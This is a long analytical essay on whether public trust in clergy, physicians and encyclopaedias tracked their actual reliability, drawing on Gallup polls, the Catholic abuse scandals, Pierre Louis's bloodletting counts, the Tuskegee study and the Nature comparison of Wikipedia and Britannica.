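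The first fall in the ratings had mostly non-Catholic causes. *Public's Esteem of Clergy Slipping* (Dart, 1993) reports that many religious leaders traced it to late-1980s scandals involving television preachers such as Jim Bakker and Jimmy Swaggart. Convictions of Catholic priests for molesting children also contributed, and by 1993 the rating was down to 53%. It recovered to 64% in 2001, although about a third of the allegations that John Jay College later counted had yet to reach the Church.

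In January 2002 the *Boston Globe* published the story of John Geoghan, a former priest with a long history of abusing children. According to *Substitution and Stigma* (Hungerman, 2011), the story was so damaging because church leaders had known about his history and kept giving him posts with access to children. People across the country came forward with accusations against other clergy. By November the clergy's rating had dropped to 52%, according to Gallup's *Effects of Year's Scandals Evident in Honesty and Ethics Ratings* (2002).

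| Year | Rate clergy's honesty "high" or "very high" | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 67% | Highest rating on record |
| 1988 | 60% | Scandals around television preachers |
| 1993 | 53% | First wave of reports about Catholic priests |
| 2001 | 64% | Recovery |
| 2002 | 52% | Boston revelations |
| 2013 | 47% | First rating below half |
| 2025 | 27% | Record low |

The last figure comes from a December 2025 poll. Another 48% of respondents called the clergy's standards average, and 18% called them low or very low, according to Good Faith Media's *Survey Finds Americans' Trust in Clergy Is at an All-Time Low* (2026).

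About four in five of the cases reported in 2002 had begun before 1980. Americans were lowering their opinion of the clergy largely because of what some priests had done a generation earlier, when recorded abuse had already been declining for some twenty years. John Jay College cautions that more recent victims may still come forward, so the decline may be smaller than it looks. If the decline is real, public trust in the clergy was highest when their conduct was near its worst and fell after it had improved.

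That doesn't make the drop in 2002 a mistake. Americans also learned that year how bishops had treated accused priests. Some of those bishops were still in charge, so even when the crimes were old, this was new evidence about the current leadership.

### Who kept the failures from view

The delay had two parts. The first was between the abuse and a complaint to the Church. Most victims were between 11 and 17 years old, and usually years passed before they or someone else complained, whatever church officials did. The second, between the complaint and public knowledge of it, was largely up to the officials. By the time of the John Jay study, the police had heard about only 640 of the accused priests, or 14%. Some of the others had died before anyone accused them, so the figure somewhat exaggerates the secrecy, but Geoghan's case was not unique. In August 2018 a Pennsylvania grand jury described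 accusations against more than 300 priests over 70 years and reported that bishops and other leaders had covered them up.

The Church's secrecy about complaints probably made other victims slower to report abuse. The surge of old accusations in 2002 suggests that many victims speak only after others have, and when a bishop kept an early complaint quiet, other victims didn't hear of it. The Church had received a third of the allegations in the study before 1993, more than enough for officials to see a pattern, while a parishioner would have known of one or two cases at most.

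Goldman's advice to judge experts by their track records could not have helped these parishioners, because the organisation that held the record had the most to lose from publishing it. An AI company that receives thousands of complaints about wrong answers and tells nobody is in a similar position, although its users can check some of the answers themselves.

### What Catholics did when they found out

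People can tell a pollster that they think less of the clergy without changing how they live, but leaving a congregation may mean losing friends and a weekly routine. Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015), in *Losing my religion*, therefore studied what people did. They compiled a list of 3,024 local scandals between 1980 and 2010, with the address of each church or other Catholic institution and the date of the first news article about the accusation. They then used an event study, which follows an outcome through the years before and after an event, to compare changes in the zip code (a US postal district) of each scandal with changes over the same years in zip codes that had no scandal.

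Before the news broke, the places later hit by scandals had followed the same trend as the others. This is evidence that the scandals did not just happen to hit places where Catholicism was already in decline. It also means that churches whose past abuse was still secret were holding up as well as the rest.

The two economists measured participation by the number of people working for religious organisations in each zip code. After a scandal in a zip code, that number fell by about 3%. Catholics made up around 30% of the population in the affected counties, so if they accounted for the whole loss, Catholic participation dropped by about 9%. The decline took around four years to reach its full size, partly because further accusers and penalties tended to follow the first article. More than ten years later, participation had not recovered.

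Lawsuits could have forced parishes to cut staff even if attendance had not fallen, so Bottan and Perez-Truglia also looked at the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. Among people raised as Catholics, about 61% attended services more than once a month. One scandal per 25,000 inhabitants lowered that share by about 12 percentage points in the long run.

The same people's religious beliefs hardly changed. Belief in God and belief in an afterlife each rose by about one point, well within the margin of error. That margin is wide enough that belief in God could have fallen by about 12 points, so the data only just rule out a decline as large as the one in attendance. The estimate for the afterlife is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 8 points unlikely. Perez-Truglia told the National Catholic Reporter that people "just abandon the religious organization" and keep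 the faith.

Many of the clergy who lost parishioners had done nothing wrong. When a newspaper revealed that a priest now working in one town had abused a child decades earlier in another, participation fell by similar amounts in both towns. The priest had often been gone for years from the town where the abuse happened, so his successors there lost parishioners because of him. Participation fell less than half as much in neighbouring zip codes, and the effect on religious employment disappeared in the zip codes just beyond those.

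This pattern does not closely match who was responsible. Where a bishop had moved an abuser from parish to parish, every parish in the diocese had the same reason to distrust that bishop, yet the losses were concentrated around the places in the news. The method compares places with each other, so it would miss any loss of trust in 2002 that Catholics everywhere shared.

Hungerman studied where people went when they left the Catholic Church, using differences between states in the number of newly accused clergy and nearly 22,000 answers to the General Social Survey from 1993 to 2006. Ten new accusations in a state lowered the share of residents who called themselves Catholic by about half a percentage point. The average after 2001 was around 15 accusations, which implies a drop of 0.75 points. Since Catholics were about a quarter of the population, roughly 3% of them had left, or some 2 million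 people.

Other religious groups initially gained about as much as the Catholic Church lost, and Hungerman found no sign that the scandal turned people away from religion in general, at least in the short run. Former Catholics did not favour the most similar church. In a 2007 Pew survey that included 3,251 of them, only 2% had become Episcopalians, whose worship and organisation resemble Catholic ones, while about four times as many had become Baptists. Most had left for other reasons, but the destinations of the roughly 180 who called the scandal an important reason in a follow-up survey were just as varied.

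Bottan and Perez-Truglia found that the switch to other denominations appeared mainly in the first three years. After that, most of the Catholics who had left reported no religion.

Protestant churches thus gained members from the scandal, though their ministers' reputation may have suffered. Between 1997 and 2002, the share of Protestants who rated the clergy highly fell from 62% to 57%, and the share of Catholics from 64% to 50%. The five-point drop among Protestants is small for a subgroup of a poll of about a thousand people, and some Protestants may have been thinking of Catholic priests when they answered.

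John Moody, a Presbyterian pastor whom Dart interviewed in 1993, suggested that people outside any congregation may be unable to tell the clergy in the news from the rest. This fits the 2002 ratings, in which only 30% of Americans without a religion rated the clergy highly, though many of them presumably already had a low opinion of the clergy. Ratings fell furthest among Catholics, so knowing a particular minister did not protect the profession's reputation among them.

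### How much of the decline was about scandal

The clergy might have lost standing even without a scandal, because Americans were becoming less religious. In 1955, 75% of Catholics had been to church in the past week, according to Gallup's *U.S. Catholics' Faith in Clergy Is Shaken*. That share averaged 45% in 2005–2008 and 39% in 2014–2017. Over about sixty years, the share of all Americans with no religion rose from 2% to 20%.

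People without a religion rate the clergy lower, so their growing numbers pull the average down even if nobody's opinion changes, but the effect is fairly small. If they rate the clergy 25 points lower than everyone else does, roughly the gap in 2002, a ten-point rise in their share of the population lowers the overall rating by two and a half points. To lower it much more than that, secularisation would have to change what people think of the clergy, including people who still belong to a church.

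Americans have also become more sceptical of professions in general. Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings* tracks the average rating of 11 occupations. That average was typically at least 40% in the early 2000s and fell to 29% in 2025. The clergy's rating dropped by 33 points between 2000 and 2025, so the general decline of roughly 11 points might account for a third of that.

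The clergy have sometimes lost public trust without an obvious scandal. When their rating fell by six points in 2009, Gallup's managing editor told Baptist News Global that the reason was unclear. Catholics' rating of the clergy fell from 57% to 44% between 2014 and 2015, and Gallup links the drop to a church study that found over 4,000 priests had been accused. That study appears to be the John Jay report, which was more than ten years old by then.

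But secularisation is too slow to explain the loss of 12 points between 2001 and 2002, or the drop from 49% to 31% among Catholics between 2017 and 2018, the year of the Pennsylvania report. It also cannot explain why participation fell in zip codes with a scandal and held up better in similar ones without one. Scandals most likely caused the sudden drops, while secularisation and the general loss of trust explain much of the slide in between. The two causes overlap, since some of the people whom the scandals drove out of the Church ended up with no religion.

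A more basic problem is that Gallup asks about honesty and ethics, whereas trusting an adviser means expecting the adviser to be right. A priest can be honest and still give bad advice about a marriage, and Augustine held that a corrupt priest can preach the truth. The ratings therefore do not show whether Americans came to expect worse advice from the clergy.

However, honesty and reliability were hard to separate on the question of whether a priest was fit to be near children. A bishop who sent a priest to a new parish was in effect telling parents that the priest was fit. Some bishops knew this was false, and Hardwig's exception for experts who cover for their colleagues applies to them. Once parents found out, they had good reason to stop taking a bishop's word about a priest's fitness.

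Newspapers could not similarly report that a baptism had failed or that there was no afterlife. In 2018, only 31% of Catholics rated the clergy's honesty highly, but 52% still said religion was very important in their lives.

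## Physicians: trust before and after medicine worked

Trust in doctors had a better chance of following results than trust in priests, because people can see a patient die but can't see a baptism fail. For most of medical history, though, neither doctors nor patients could tell whether a treatment worked. Doctors bled people with fevers and inflammation from the time of Hippocrates until well into the nineteenth century, and many were sure they had seen it help. *Once upon a time, inflammation*, a history of the subject, quotes Guy Patin, a seventeenth-century dean of the Paris medical school, who thought no other remedy worked so many miracles. He based this on having bled his wife twelve times for pleurisy, his son twenty times for a fever and himself seven times.

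### Why experience did not expose bloodletting

Patin could not know how his family would have done without the bleeding. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 85% of pneumonia patients recover untreated and 75% recover if a doctor bleeds them. If a doctor bleeds 40 patients, about 30 will recover. About 34 would have recovered without the bleeding, so it killed about four people. But those four look just like the six who would have died anyway, and the 30 survivors will probably recommend the doctor.

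A patient's family has even less to go on:

| Treatment | Patients who recover | Chance that a family with four cases sees at least three recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bleeding | 75% | 74% |
| None | 85% | 89% |
| An effective drug | 95% | 99% |

Most families with the harmful doctor will be satisfied. Discovering the harm requires comparing patients who were bled with similar patients who were not. Even then, the usual statistical test needs about 250 patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference.

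Goldman's novice can judge a mechanic by whether the repairs work, because cars do not mend themselves. People often recover from illness without treatment, so someone who follows a chatbot's advice for treating a cold and feels better a week later has learned almost nothing about how reliable the chatbot is.

The invented figures are close to the real ones. *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia* (Brabin, 2021) collected reports from European hospitals between 1820 and 1859. About 20% of the pneumonia patients died where doctors bled them, and about 13% where they did not. Bleeding may not explain the whole gap, since most of the patients who weren't bled fell ill later, after the practice had declined, and their ages and other treatments may have differed. At least four in five patients recovered, with or without bleeding.

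Bleeding also brought quick relief. An anonymous 1836 review titled *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* quotes the Paris physician Pierre Louis on a young man with pneumonia who was struggling to breathe. Doctors took 25 ounces of blood, until he fainted, and he soon felt much better. The next day many onlookers thought the disease was gone, but it had spread further through his lung, and he did not begin to recover until the ninth or tenth day. The reviewer thought such relief explained why doctors in all ages and countries had bled people with chest infections.

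When bleeding did not help a patient, British doctors of the previous generation concluded that they had not taken enough blood, and bled the patient again.

### Pierre Louis counts the deaths

The Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont, who opposed bloodletting, proposed a randomised trial of it in the seventeenth century, according to Brabin, but there is no record that anyone carried it out. Bloodletting became even more popular in early nineteenth-century France, where François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs and treated them with leeches. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833, according to *The bloodletting controversy*, by the epidemiologist Alfredo Morabia, in the James Lind Library.

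Louis doubted Broussais's theory and selected from his own case records 77 pneumonia patients who had been in perfect health before they fell ill. Doctors had first bled 41 within four days of the first symptoms, and the other 36 between the fifth and ninth days. Of the patients bled early, 18 died (44%), compared with 9 (25%) of those bled late. Louis called the result "startling and apparently absurd".

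He then looked for other explanations. Nearly twice as many patients in the early group were over fifty, which he thought must have affected their death rate. Patients bled late might also have been past the worst already, but he found no difference between the groups in the severity of their symptoms.

Patients who were bled early were ill for about three days less on average, but Louis calculated this average only from the 50 patients who recovered. A doctor who judged the treatment by how quickly his surviving patients got better would have chosen early bleeding, even though more patients died after it.

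The study could not show whether bleeding was better than nothing, since every patient lost blood. It was also small. According to Morabia, the early group does worse however one analyses the data, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Louis concluded that bleeding had limited value but that doctors should still use it in severe cases. He also argued for comparing much larger groups. He imagined 500 patients receiving one treatment and 500 another, with doctors choosing both groups "indiscriminately", and reasoned that although no two patients are alike, their differences would roughly balance out in groups of that size.

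Some doctors were hostile to Louis's counting. A contemporary review, *Medical and Physiological Commentaries*, called it "immeasurably over-rated". The 1836 reviewer admired the counting, and complained that each doctor learned alone and took his skill with him when he died. Within twenty years of Louis's study, researchers in seven European countries had published death rates for pneumonia. Bloodletting declined, though Morabia finds it hard to say how much Louis contributed, because Broussais's ideas were already losing support. In 1892 William Osler's textbook, which soon became a standard work, still recommended taking about half a litre of blood for pneumonia.

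### How American doctors gained authority

No opinion polls cover the decades in which American doctors became a respected profession, so historians infer trust from laws, incomes and what patients did. The sociologist Paul Starr wrote the best-known account, *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982). In the early nineteenth century, doctors competed with herbalists, homeopaths and home remedies, and few grew rich. Most states that had licensing laws repealed them in the 1830s and 1840s, when many voters regarded a medical licence as an unearned privilege. That view had some merit, because doctors' treatments for pneumonia were often harmful.

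States began bringing back medical licensing in the 1870s. In 1910 Abraham Flexner, an educator working for the Carnegie Foundation, published a report on the 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. Many had hardly any laboratories and admitted almost anyone who could pay. The number of American schools fell from 131 in 1910 to 95 in 1915. Starr points out that the decline had started before Flexner's report, because stricter licensing was already making cheap schools unprofitable. Five of the seven schools that trained Black doctors eventually closed. The number of hospitals grew from fewer than 200 in the early 1870s to more than 4,000 by 1910, and they changed from refuges for the poor into places where surgeons operated on anyone.

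Starr traces professional authority to two sources, legitimacy and dependence. Patients accept a doctor's judgement because they think it is well founded, but also because they need the doctor's signature to enter a hospital, buy certain drugs or claim on their insurance. Because dependence can keep patients coming even if they have doubts, the number of people who see doctors is an unreliable guide to how much they trust them.

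Setting the main treatments beside the institutions gives a rough idea of which came first:

| Period | Treatments that worked | Institutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1870 | Smallpox vaccination, anaesthesia | Few licensing laws |
| 1870–1910 | Antiseptic surgery, diphtheria antitoxin | Licensing returns, hospitals multiply |
| 1910–1935 | Insulin, a first drug for syphilis | Flexner's report, weak schools close |
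| 1935–1965 | Sulfa drugs, penicillin, polio vaccine | Prescription rules, health insurance through employers |

Doctors had licences, reformed schools and modern hospitals before they could cure most infections. A patient with pneumonia in 1925 saw a well-trained professional who could do little more for the disease than a doctor of 1880. But surgery had become much safer by 1900, and diphtheria antitoxin saved children whose parents had expected them to die. These results were easier to see than the effects of bleeding, because few patients with a burst appendix got better on their own. It seems likely that doctors earned real trust through success in a few fields, and that this trust then spread, through a common licence and title, to fields in which they had little to offer, so it would have failed the test of discrimination.

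The licence was a poor remedy for this, because examiners could test only whether candidates knew what the profession believed. A candidate who had learned from Osler would have recommended bleeding for pneumonia and passed. Institutions began testing treatments much later. In 1948 British researchers published a randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, and in 1962 the US Congress required drug makers to show that new drugs were effective. From then on, patients who trusted an approved drug were relying indirectly on the kind of comparison that Louis had wanted.

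Public confidence in medicine later fell, even as its results continued to improve. In 1966, 73% of Americans told the Harris poll that they had great confidence in the leaders of medicine. By 2012 only 34% did, although the death rate from heart disease had fallen by more than half since 1966. Confidence in the leaders of most other American institutions also dropped, so much of this decline probably had little to do with medicine.

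### The Tuskegee disclosure

In those years, one study gave Black men good reason to distrust doctors. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, most of whom had syphilis, to see how the disease progressed untreated. Its doctors told the men they had "bad blood" and let them believe they were being treated. They withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment in the mid-1940s, and discouraged the men from seeing other doctors. The men received hot meals and money for their burials. Doctors could read about the study in medical journals, but the public didn't know about it until Jean Heller of the Associated Press exposed it in 1972. By then most of the men had died, many of them from syphilis.

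To find out how the news affected other Black men, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, compared changes in health and the use of doctors among people aged 45 to 74. They expected the strongest reaction from Black men living near Tuskegee, who most resembled the victims. Their method compares outcomes before and after 1972, between Black men and another group, and between places nearer to Tuskegee and places further away. If, for example, yearly visits to doctors fell by 1.5 among Black men nearby, by 0.5 among Black men far away, and by 0.3 among white men in both places, the drop specific to Black men would be 1.2 visits nearby and 0.2 far away. The estimated effect of the disclosure would be the difference between those two drops, or one fewer visit a year.

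For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, older Black men made 1.29 fewer doctor visits a year relative to white men and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women, a drop of 20–30% from their average before 1972. They also entered hospital less often but stayed longer, as one would expect if they waited until they were sicker. Their death rate rose by about 4% relative to white men and 7% relative to Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker calculate that the disclosure reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, or about 35% of the 1980 gap between Black and white men.

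Other researchers have challenged these figures. The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* points out that the area around Tuskegee covers almost exactly the Deep South, where Black men's health could have worsened for many other reasons. It also doubts that Black women are a good comparison group, since they surely talked to Black men about their fears. But if the women lost trust too, comparing the men with them may understate the effect. *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a reanalysis in an economics journal, finds that the study behind the figures rests on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods and gives no credible evidence of a rise in deaths.

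Alsan and Wanamaker anticipated the point about geography. Their results hold in the South alone, and when they repeat the analysis with other places in Tuskegee's position, 92% to 98% of them produce a smaller effect. Their evidence about trust itself is weaker. It comes from a 1998 survey in which Black men closer to Tuskegee were more suspicious of doctors. Because the survey was taken 26 years after the disclosure, it cannot show that these men became more suspicious in 1972. The disclosure probably did keep some men away from doctors, but the estimate of 1.4 years is too uncertain to rely on.

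Black men learned from the Tuskegee scandal that some doctors would let them die for the sake of research. The scandal didn't show that medicine was ineffective, since the doctors knew penicillin worked when they withheld it. Expecting a doctor's advice to be right means expecting the doctor both to know the answer and to give it honestly, and after 1972 a Black man had reason to doubt the doctor's honesty however much medicine had improved. Avoiding doctors had also become more dangerous. Someone who avoided them out of distrust in 1832 might well have lived longer, but someone who did so in 1975 would have gone without effective drugs for high blood pressure.

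### The fall after 2020

Americans' opinion of doctors rose and then dropped sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gallup's *Americans' Ratings of U.S. Professions Stay Historically Low* reports that the share who rated doctors' honesty and ethics "high" or "very high" rose from 65% in 2019 to a record 77% in 2020, then fell to 53% in 2024, the lowest since the mid-1990s. In December 2025 it was 57%, still about twice the clergy's rating.

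*Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) found a larger drop. In 24 survey rounds covering more than 443,000 Americans, the share with "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, and it fell in every demographic group. However, the question changed. Until August 2022 it asked whether doctors and hospitals would do the right thing about the COVID-19 outbreak, and afterwards whether they would do what is right in general. When about 4,000 people answered both versions, their answers were closely correlated, but one version could still produce lower trust overall. The change in wording can't explain the whole decline, because the share had already fallen to 57% by January 2022, according to *Is There a Crisis of Trust in Science and Medicine?* (Esty, 2025), an interview with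 Perlis.

The decline then stopped. Perlis's figure was still just over 40% in April 2025. In August 2026, 87% of people surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania were confident that their own doctor, nurse or other main provider gave trustworthy information about public health, almost the same share as in 2023 and 2024. In Research!America's *How trustworthy are the following sources of medical and health information?*, the share who called health providers "very trustworthy" rose from 46% in 2025 to 51% in 2026.

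| Survey question | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup: doctors' honesty "high" or "very high" | 77% | | 53% | 57% | |
| Perlis and colleagues: "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals | 72% (April) | 57% (January) | 40% (January) | just over 40% (April) | |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: confident in own provider | | | 88% (September) | | 87% (August) |

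The gap between 40% and 87% is smaller than it looks, because Annenberg's 87% includes people who are "somewhat" confident, and only 46% are "very" confident. Still, many people judge their own doctor separately from the profession. Perlis often hears people say that they don't like doctors but like their own. They may know something about that doctor that a poll about doctors in general can't measure, or they may be judging by manner, as Giddens thought people do at access points.

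Doctors' competence did not rise and fall with the ratings. The ratings peaked in 2020, when doctors faced a new disease with few proven treatments and, for most of the year, no vaccine. They fell as vaccines and better treatments arrived. Doctors probably did not become so much worse at treating other illnesses in four years, though postponed operations and exhausted staff did make care worse for some patients. Answers to a question about honesty may also have reflected gratitude in 2020, when doctors were risking infection to treat strangers.

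People who distrusted doctors gave reasons that were partly about performance. Perlis and colleagues asked them why, and had a language model sort 200 answers from people with the least trust. The most common reason, given by 35%, was that doctors or hospitals put profit before patients. Another 27.5% complained of poor care or negligence, and 13.5% saw outside agendas. Perlis told Esty that patients now sense the insurance company in the room with them, and that public health experts did not help their own standing by making definite statements that they later withdrew. Those reversals gave people who heard them reason to expect less accurate advice about COVID-19, but were weak evidence about whether a family doctor could treat diabetes.

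Neil O'Brian, a political scientist, told the Oregon radio station KLCC (2025) that during the 2010s Americans' trust in the military, education and the press divided by party, while trust in medicine did not. That changed in 2020. In *Partisanship and Trust in Personal Doctors*, O'Brian and Kent (2025) argue that the conflict over COVID-19 also affected how people saw their own doctors. They found in an experiment that people are more willing to seek care from a doctor who shares their politics. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, about three in ten Republicans said the pandemic had lowered their trust in their personal doctor, according to *Polarization, the Pandemic, and Public Trust in Health System Actors*.

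Trust can change within groups even when the overall average barely moves. In 2021 Gallup found that Americans trusted their doctor's advice about as much as in 2002, but Democrats trusted it more and Republicans less. Unless Democrats' doctors had improved while Republicans' doctors got worse, at least one party's trust had changed for reasons other than medical skill.

Distrust of treatments that work can harm people's health. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) followed Americans born around 1980. Conservatives and liberals were about equally healthy in 2008–2009. Between 2020 and 2022, 0.2% of the "very liberal" died of internal causes such as cancer and heart disease, and the rate was 1.14 percentage points higher among the "very conservative". COVID-19 deaths and demographic differences do not fully explain the gap. In a separate opinion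 survey, people on the right with chronic illnesses were more doubtful that their medicines were safe and effective. Elder and O'Brian stress that their findings are descriptive, and about half of the earlier gap in health arose because less healthy people became conservative and healthier people became liberal.

Trust in government health agencies has fallen even faster than trust in doctors did. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that the share of Americans who trust health recommendations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) dropped from 77% to 50% between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The CDC had come under new political leadership, and 68% of the public thought that federal health leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on advice from the CDC and other agencies. Local health agencies,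 which had no such change in leadership, still had the trust of 70%.

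## Encyclopaedias: Britannica and Wikipedia

A patient in 1830 had no way to find out whether bleeding worked, but a reader who doubts an encyclopaedia's entry on the date of a treaty or the anatomy of a camel can look in another book. If people's trust follows reliability wherever they can check it, it should have done so with encyclopaedias.

### How Britannica made its name

A printer and an engraver founded the Encyclopaedia Britannica in Edinburgh in 1768. Its editors later recruited famous contributors, including Walter Scott, Sigmund Freud, Marie Curie and Albert Einstein, who wrote the article on space-time. They wrote for little money. Time's *Education* column reported in the 1940s that Britannica paid experts two cents a word, and that George Bernard Shaw had accepted $68.40 for 3,420 words on socialism.

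Articles also went through a good deal of checking. Jordan (1965), in *EB's Editor*, describes how a subject adviser read each draft, an assistant editor then revised it, and the author had to approve any major change. Some 10,000 people had written for the 1965 edition, and 42 of them had won Nobel Prizes. Goldman would count these as credentials, and they were good ones. But a laureate's prize was evidence of quality for only the article or two they had written, out of nearly 40,000 in the same set.

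Many people first encountered Britannica in a library, and many others through a salesman. William Benton, an advertising executive, took over the company in 1943. He thought Britannica was one of the best-known trade names in the world, with "150 years of promotion behind it", according to Hyman (1969) in *The Lives of William Benton*. By 1964 he had 5,000 full-time door-to-door salesmen, Time's *Publishing* column reported. A set cost between $1,500 and $2,000 in 1990. Govindarajan and Kopallé (2002) explain in *Encyclopædia Britannica, Inc. (A)* that salespeople relied heavily on Britannica's upmarket image, and that many parents believed the books would give their children an advantage at school. They also reprint a 1960s sales script for another encyclopaedia, in which the salesman holds up a full-size picture of the set in its bookcase and assures the family that the world's greatest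 experts wrote it. He also promises fifty research reports on subjects of the family's choice, but he never looks anything up in the encyclopaedia.

Under its agreement with Benton, the University of Chicago lent Britannica its name and its professors' advice. It could withdraw the name if standards slipped and the company did not fix the problem within eighteen months of a warning. But the university also profited from the reputation it was supposed to police, through a royalty on American sales that had brought it $25 million by 1964. Withdrawing the name would not have ended this income at once, because Benton would have had to keep paying for at least five years.

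### Einbinder's list of mistakes

The physicist Harvey Einbinder looked up Galileo in the 1958 edition of the Britannica and read that he had dropped weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a story a scholar had debunked in 1935. Einbinder began checking other articles in his spare time, published some of the results in magazines in 1960 and 1961, and expanded them into a book, *The Myth of the Britannica* (1964).

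Goggin (1964) reviewed Einbinder's book in *College and Research Libraries* and picked out some of its examples. According to the article on feathers, people used them mainly to make quill pens. The article on camels still described them as storing water in their humps. More than a decade after Franklin Roosevelt's death, his biography still stopped at his first term as president. Einbinder also listed 666 articles in the 1963 edition that the editors had reprinted whole from editions published between 1875 and 1911.

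Robert Hutchins, the chairman of Britannica's board of editors, replied that the early magazine articles had criticised only 90 of its 42,000 entries, according to Kirkus Reviews. That is about 0.2%, but it would measure Britannica's reliability only if Einbinder had checked all 42,000. The figure of 666 is also hard to interpret, since an essay from 1885 on a Latin poet may still be sound. To estimate how often Britannica was right, somebody would have had to choose articles without knowing which were bad and ask specialists to read them.

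People had long complained that Britannica was out of date. According to The Spectator's *Exploding the EB* (1964), when *The Times* of London was promoting the set around 1898, someone joked that the newspaper was behind the encyclopaedia but "the encyclopaedia is behind the times". In a 1942 memorandum to Hutchins, then president of the University of Chicago, Benton warned that scholars everywhere would criticise them if they revised the set year by year instead of bringing out a new edition, but he recommended doing it anyway. By the mid-1950s Benton and the board of editors could see that revision was falling behind. In 1957, three years before Einbinder's first article, they approved a ten-year overhaul, and salesmen kept selling the old text while the editors changed 33 million of the set's 36 million words.

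### What buyers did

The New York Review of Books judged in January 1964 that Einbinder had proved his case and that Britannica had come out of the affair with some shame and "an ever-increasing cash profit".

| Year | Company's sales | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1943 | $3 million | Benton takes over |
| 1963 | $125 million | Two years after Einbinder's magazine articles |
| Late 1960s | Over $200 million | The overhaul is finished |
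| 1990 | $650 million | Highest figure on record |
| 1996 | About $325 million | Three years after Microsoft's Encarta |

Part of the growth in the 1960s came from acquisitions, though Merriam, the dictionary publisher that Britannica bought in 1964, had sales of only about $6 million a year. The text was also improving, so the sales figures do not prove that buyers didn't care about mistakes. Still, a detailed and public attack did the company no visible harm, and a family choosing a set in 1964 could not tell how far the overhaul had got. Inflation accounts for much of the 1990 record, since $200 million in the late 1960s was worth about $700 million at 1990 prices.

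Accuracy had little to do with the eventual collapse in Britannica's sales. In 1993 Microsoft brought out Encarta, an encyclopaedia on CD-ROM that cost less than $100 and that many computer makers gave away. Much of its text came from Funk & Wagnalls, which was sold in American supermarkets. Families that might once have bought the most distinguished encyclopaedia settled for a plainer one that came with the computer. Britannica sold 117,000 sets in 1990 and 51,000 in 1994, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Britannica for Sale*.

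Sales are a poor guide to trust, because most owners hardly used the books. *Wikipedia Didn't Kill Britannica. Windows Did* cites the company's own market research, which found that the typical owner opened a volume less than once a year. If one entry in ten had contained a mistake, that owner would have come across about one mistake a decade, and might not have recognised it. According to The Star's *Britannica's bold 21st century rewrite* (2025), people often bought a set to show that they cared about knowledge, and what it said about the camel's hump didn't matter for that purpose. After sales had fallen, Education Week (2003) found that parents, teachers and librarians still regarded encyclopaedias as safe and trustworthy places for children to do research.

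### Wikipedia and the *Nature* test

Wikipedia, which started in 2001, had no credentials. Anyone could write or edit its articles, and contributors usually used pseudonyms. In 2004 Robert McHenry, a former editor-in-chief of Britannica, compared Wikipedia's readers to visitors to a public lavatory, who cannot know who was there before them. In November 2005 the journalist John Seigenthaler revealed that his Wikipedia biography had linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy for about four months. A prankster had made up the claim, and no reader had corrected it.

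About two weeks later *Nature* published *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Giles, 2005), the first well-known test of Wikipedia against Britannica. The journal's news staff chose topics in advance from a wide range of sciences and took 50 pairs of articles from the two websites. They sent each pair to a specialist without revealing which encyclopaedia each article came from, and asked the specialist to look for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. The staff then counted the problems reported in the 42 usable replies.

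| | Britannica | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in 42 articles | 123 | 162 |
| Average per article | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Serious errors | 4 | 4 |

*Nature* announced that Wikipedia came close to Britannica in accuracy. Three months later Encyclopædia Britannica published a furious reply, *Fatally Flawed* (2006), and demanded a retraction. The reply disputed that the two were close, pointing out that Wikipedia had a third more errors. It also complained that *Nature* had taken some texts from Britannica's yearbook and its encyclopaedia for students, and had sent one reviewer only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids and then counted omissions. The "article" on the aldol reaction consisted of passages from two Britannica entries, joined by a clause that the company said *Nature*'s editors had written. Nobody had checked the reviewers' claims, and one reviewer had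 marked the correct spelling "Crotone" as an error.

Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison. The journal said it had set out to compare websites, so it could use any text that Britannica's site returned on a topic, and that it had also shortened some Wikipedia articles. It admitted that it had not checked the reviewers' claims, but argued that any mistakes would have affected both encyclopaedias equally because the reviewers did not know which encyclopaedia each text came from. Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the points against it.

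*Nature*'s argument about the reviewers is good. Suppose Britannica was right to reject 60 of its 123 errors. If an equally determined defender of Wikipedia could have rejected the same share, the totals would have been 63 and 83, and Wikipedia would still have had about a third more. The argument is weaker for the excerpts. Britannica tended to cover a subject in one long article with many parts, and a reviewer who sees only one part will find omissions that the full article does not have. Some reviewers may also have guessed the source, since they complained that many Wikipedia articles were badly organised. The first problem would have made Britannica look worse than it was, and the second would have done the same to Wikipedia, but nobody can say by how much.

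The absolute numbers are less certain than the comparison. A blog post, *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, found that topics with many errors in one encyclopaedia tended to have many in the other (a correlation of 0.57), possibly because some subjects are harder to write about or some reviewers were pickier. But even if only half of the 123 errors attributed to Britannica were real, it averaged about one and a half per article. Hutchins had spoken of 90 faulty articles in 42,000, or one in every 467.

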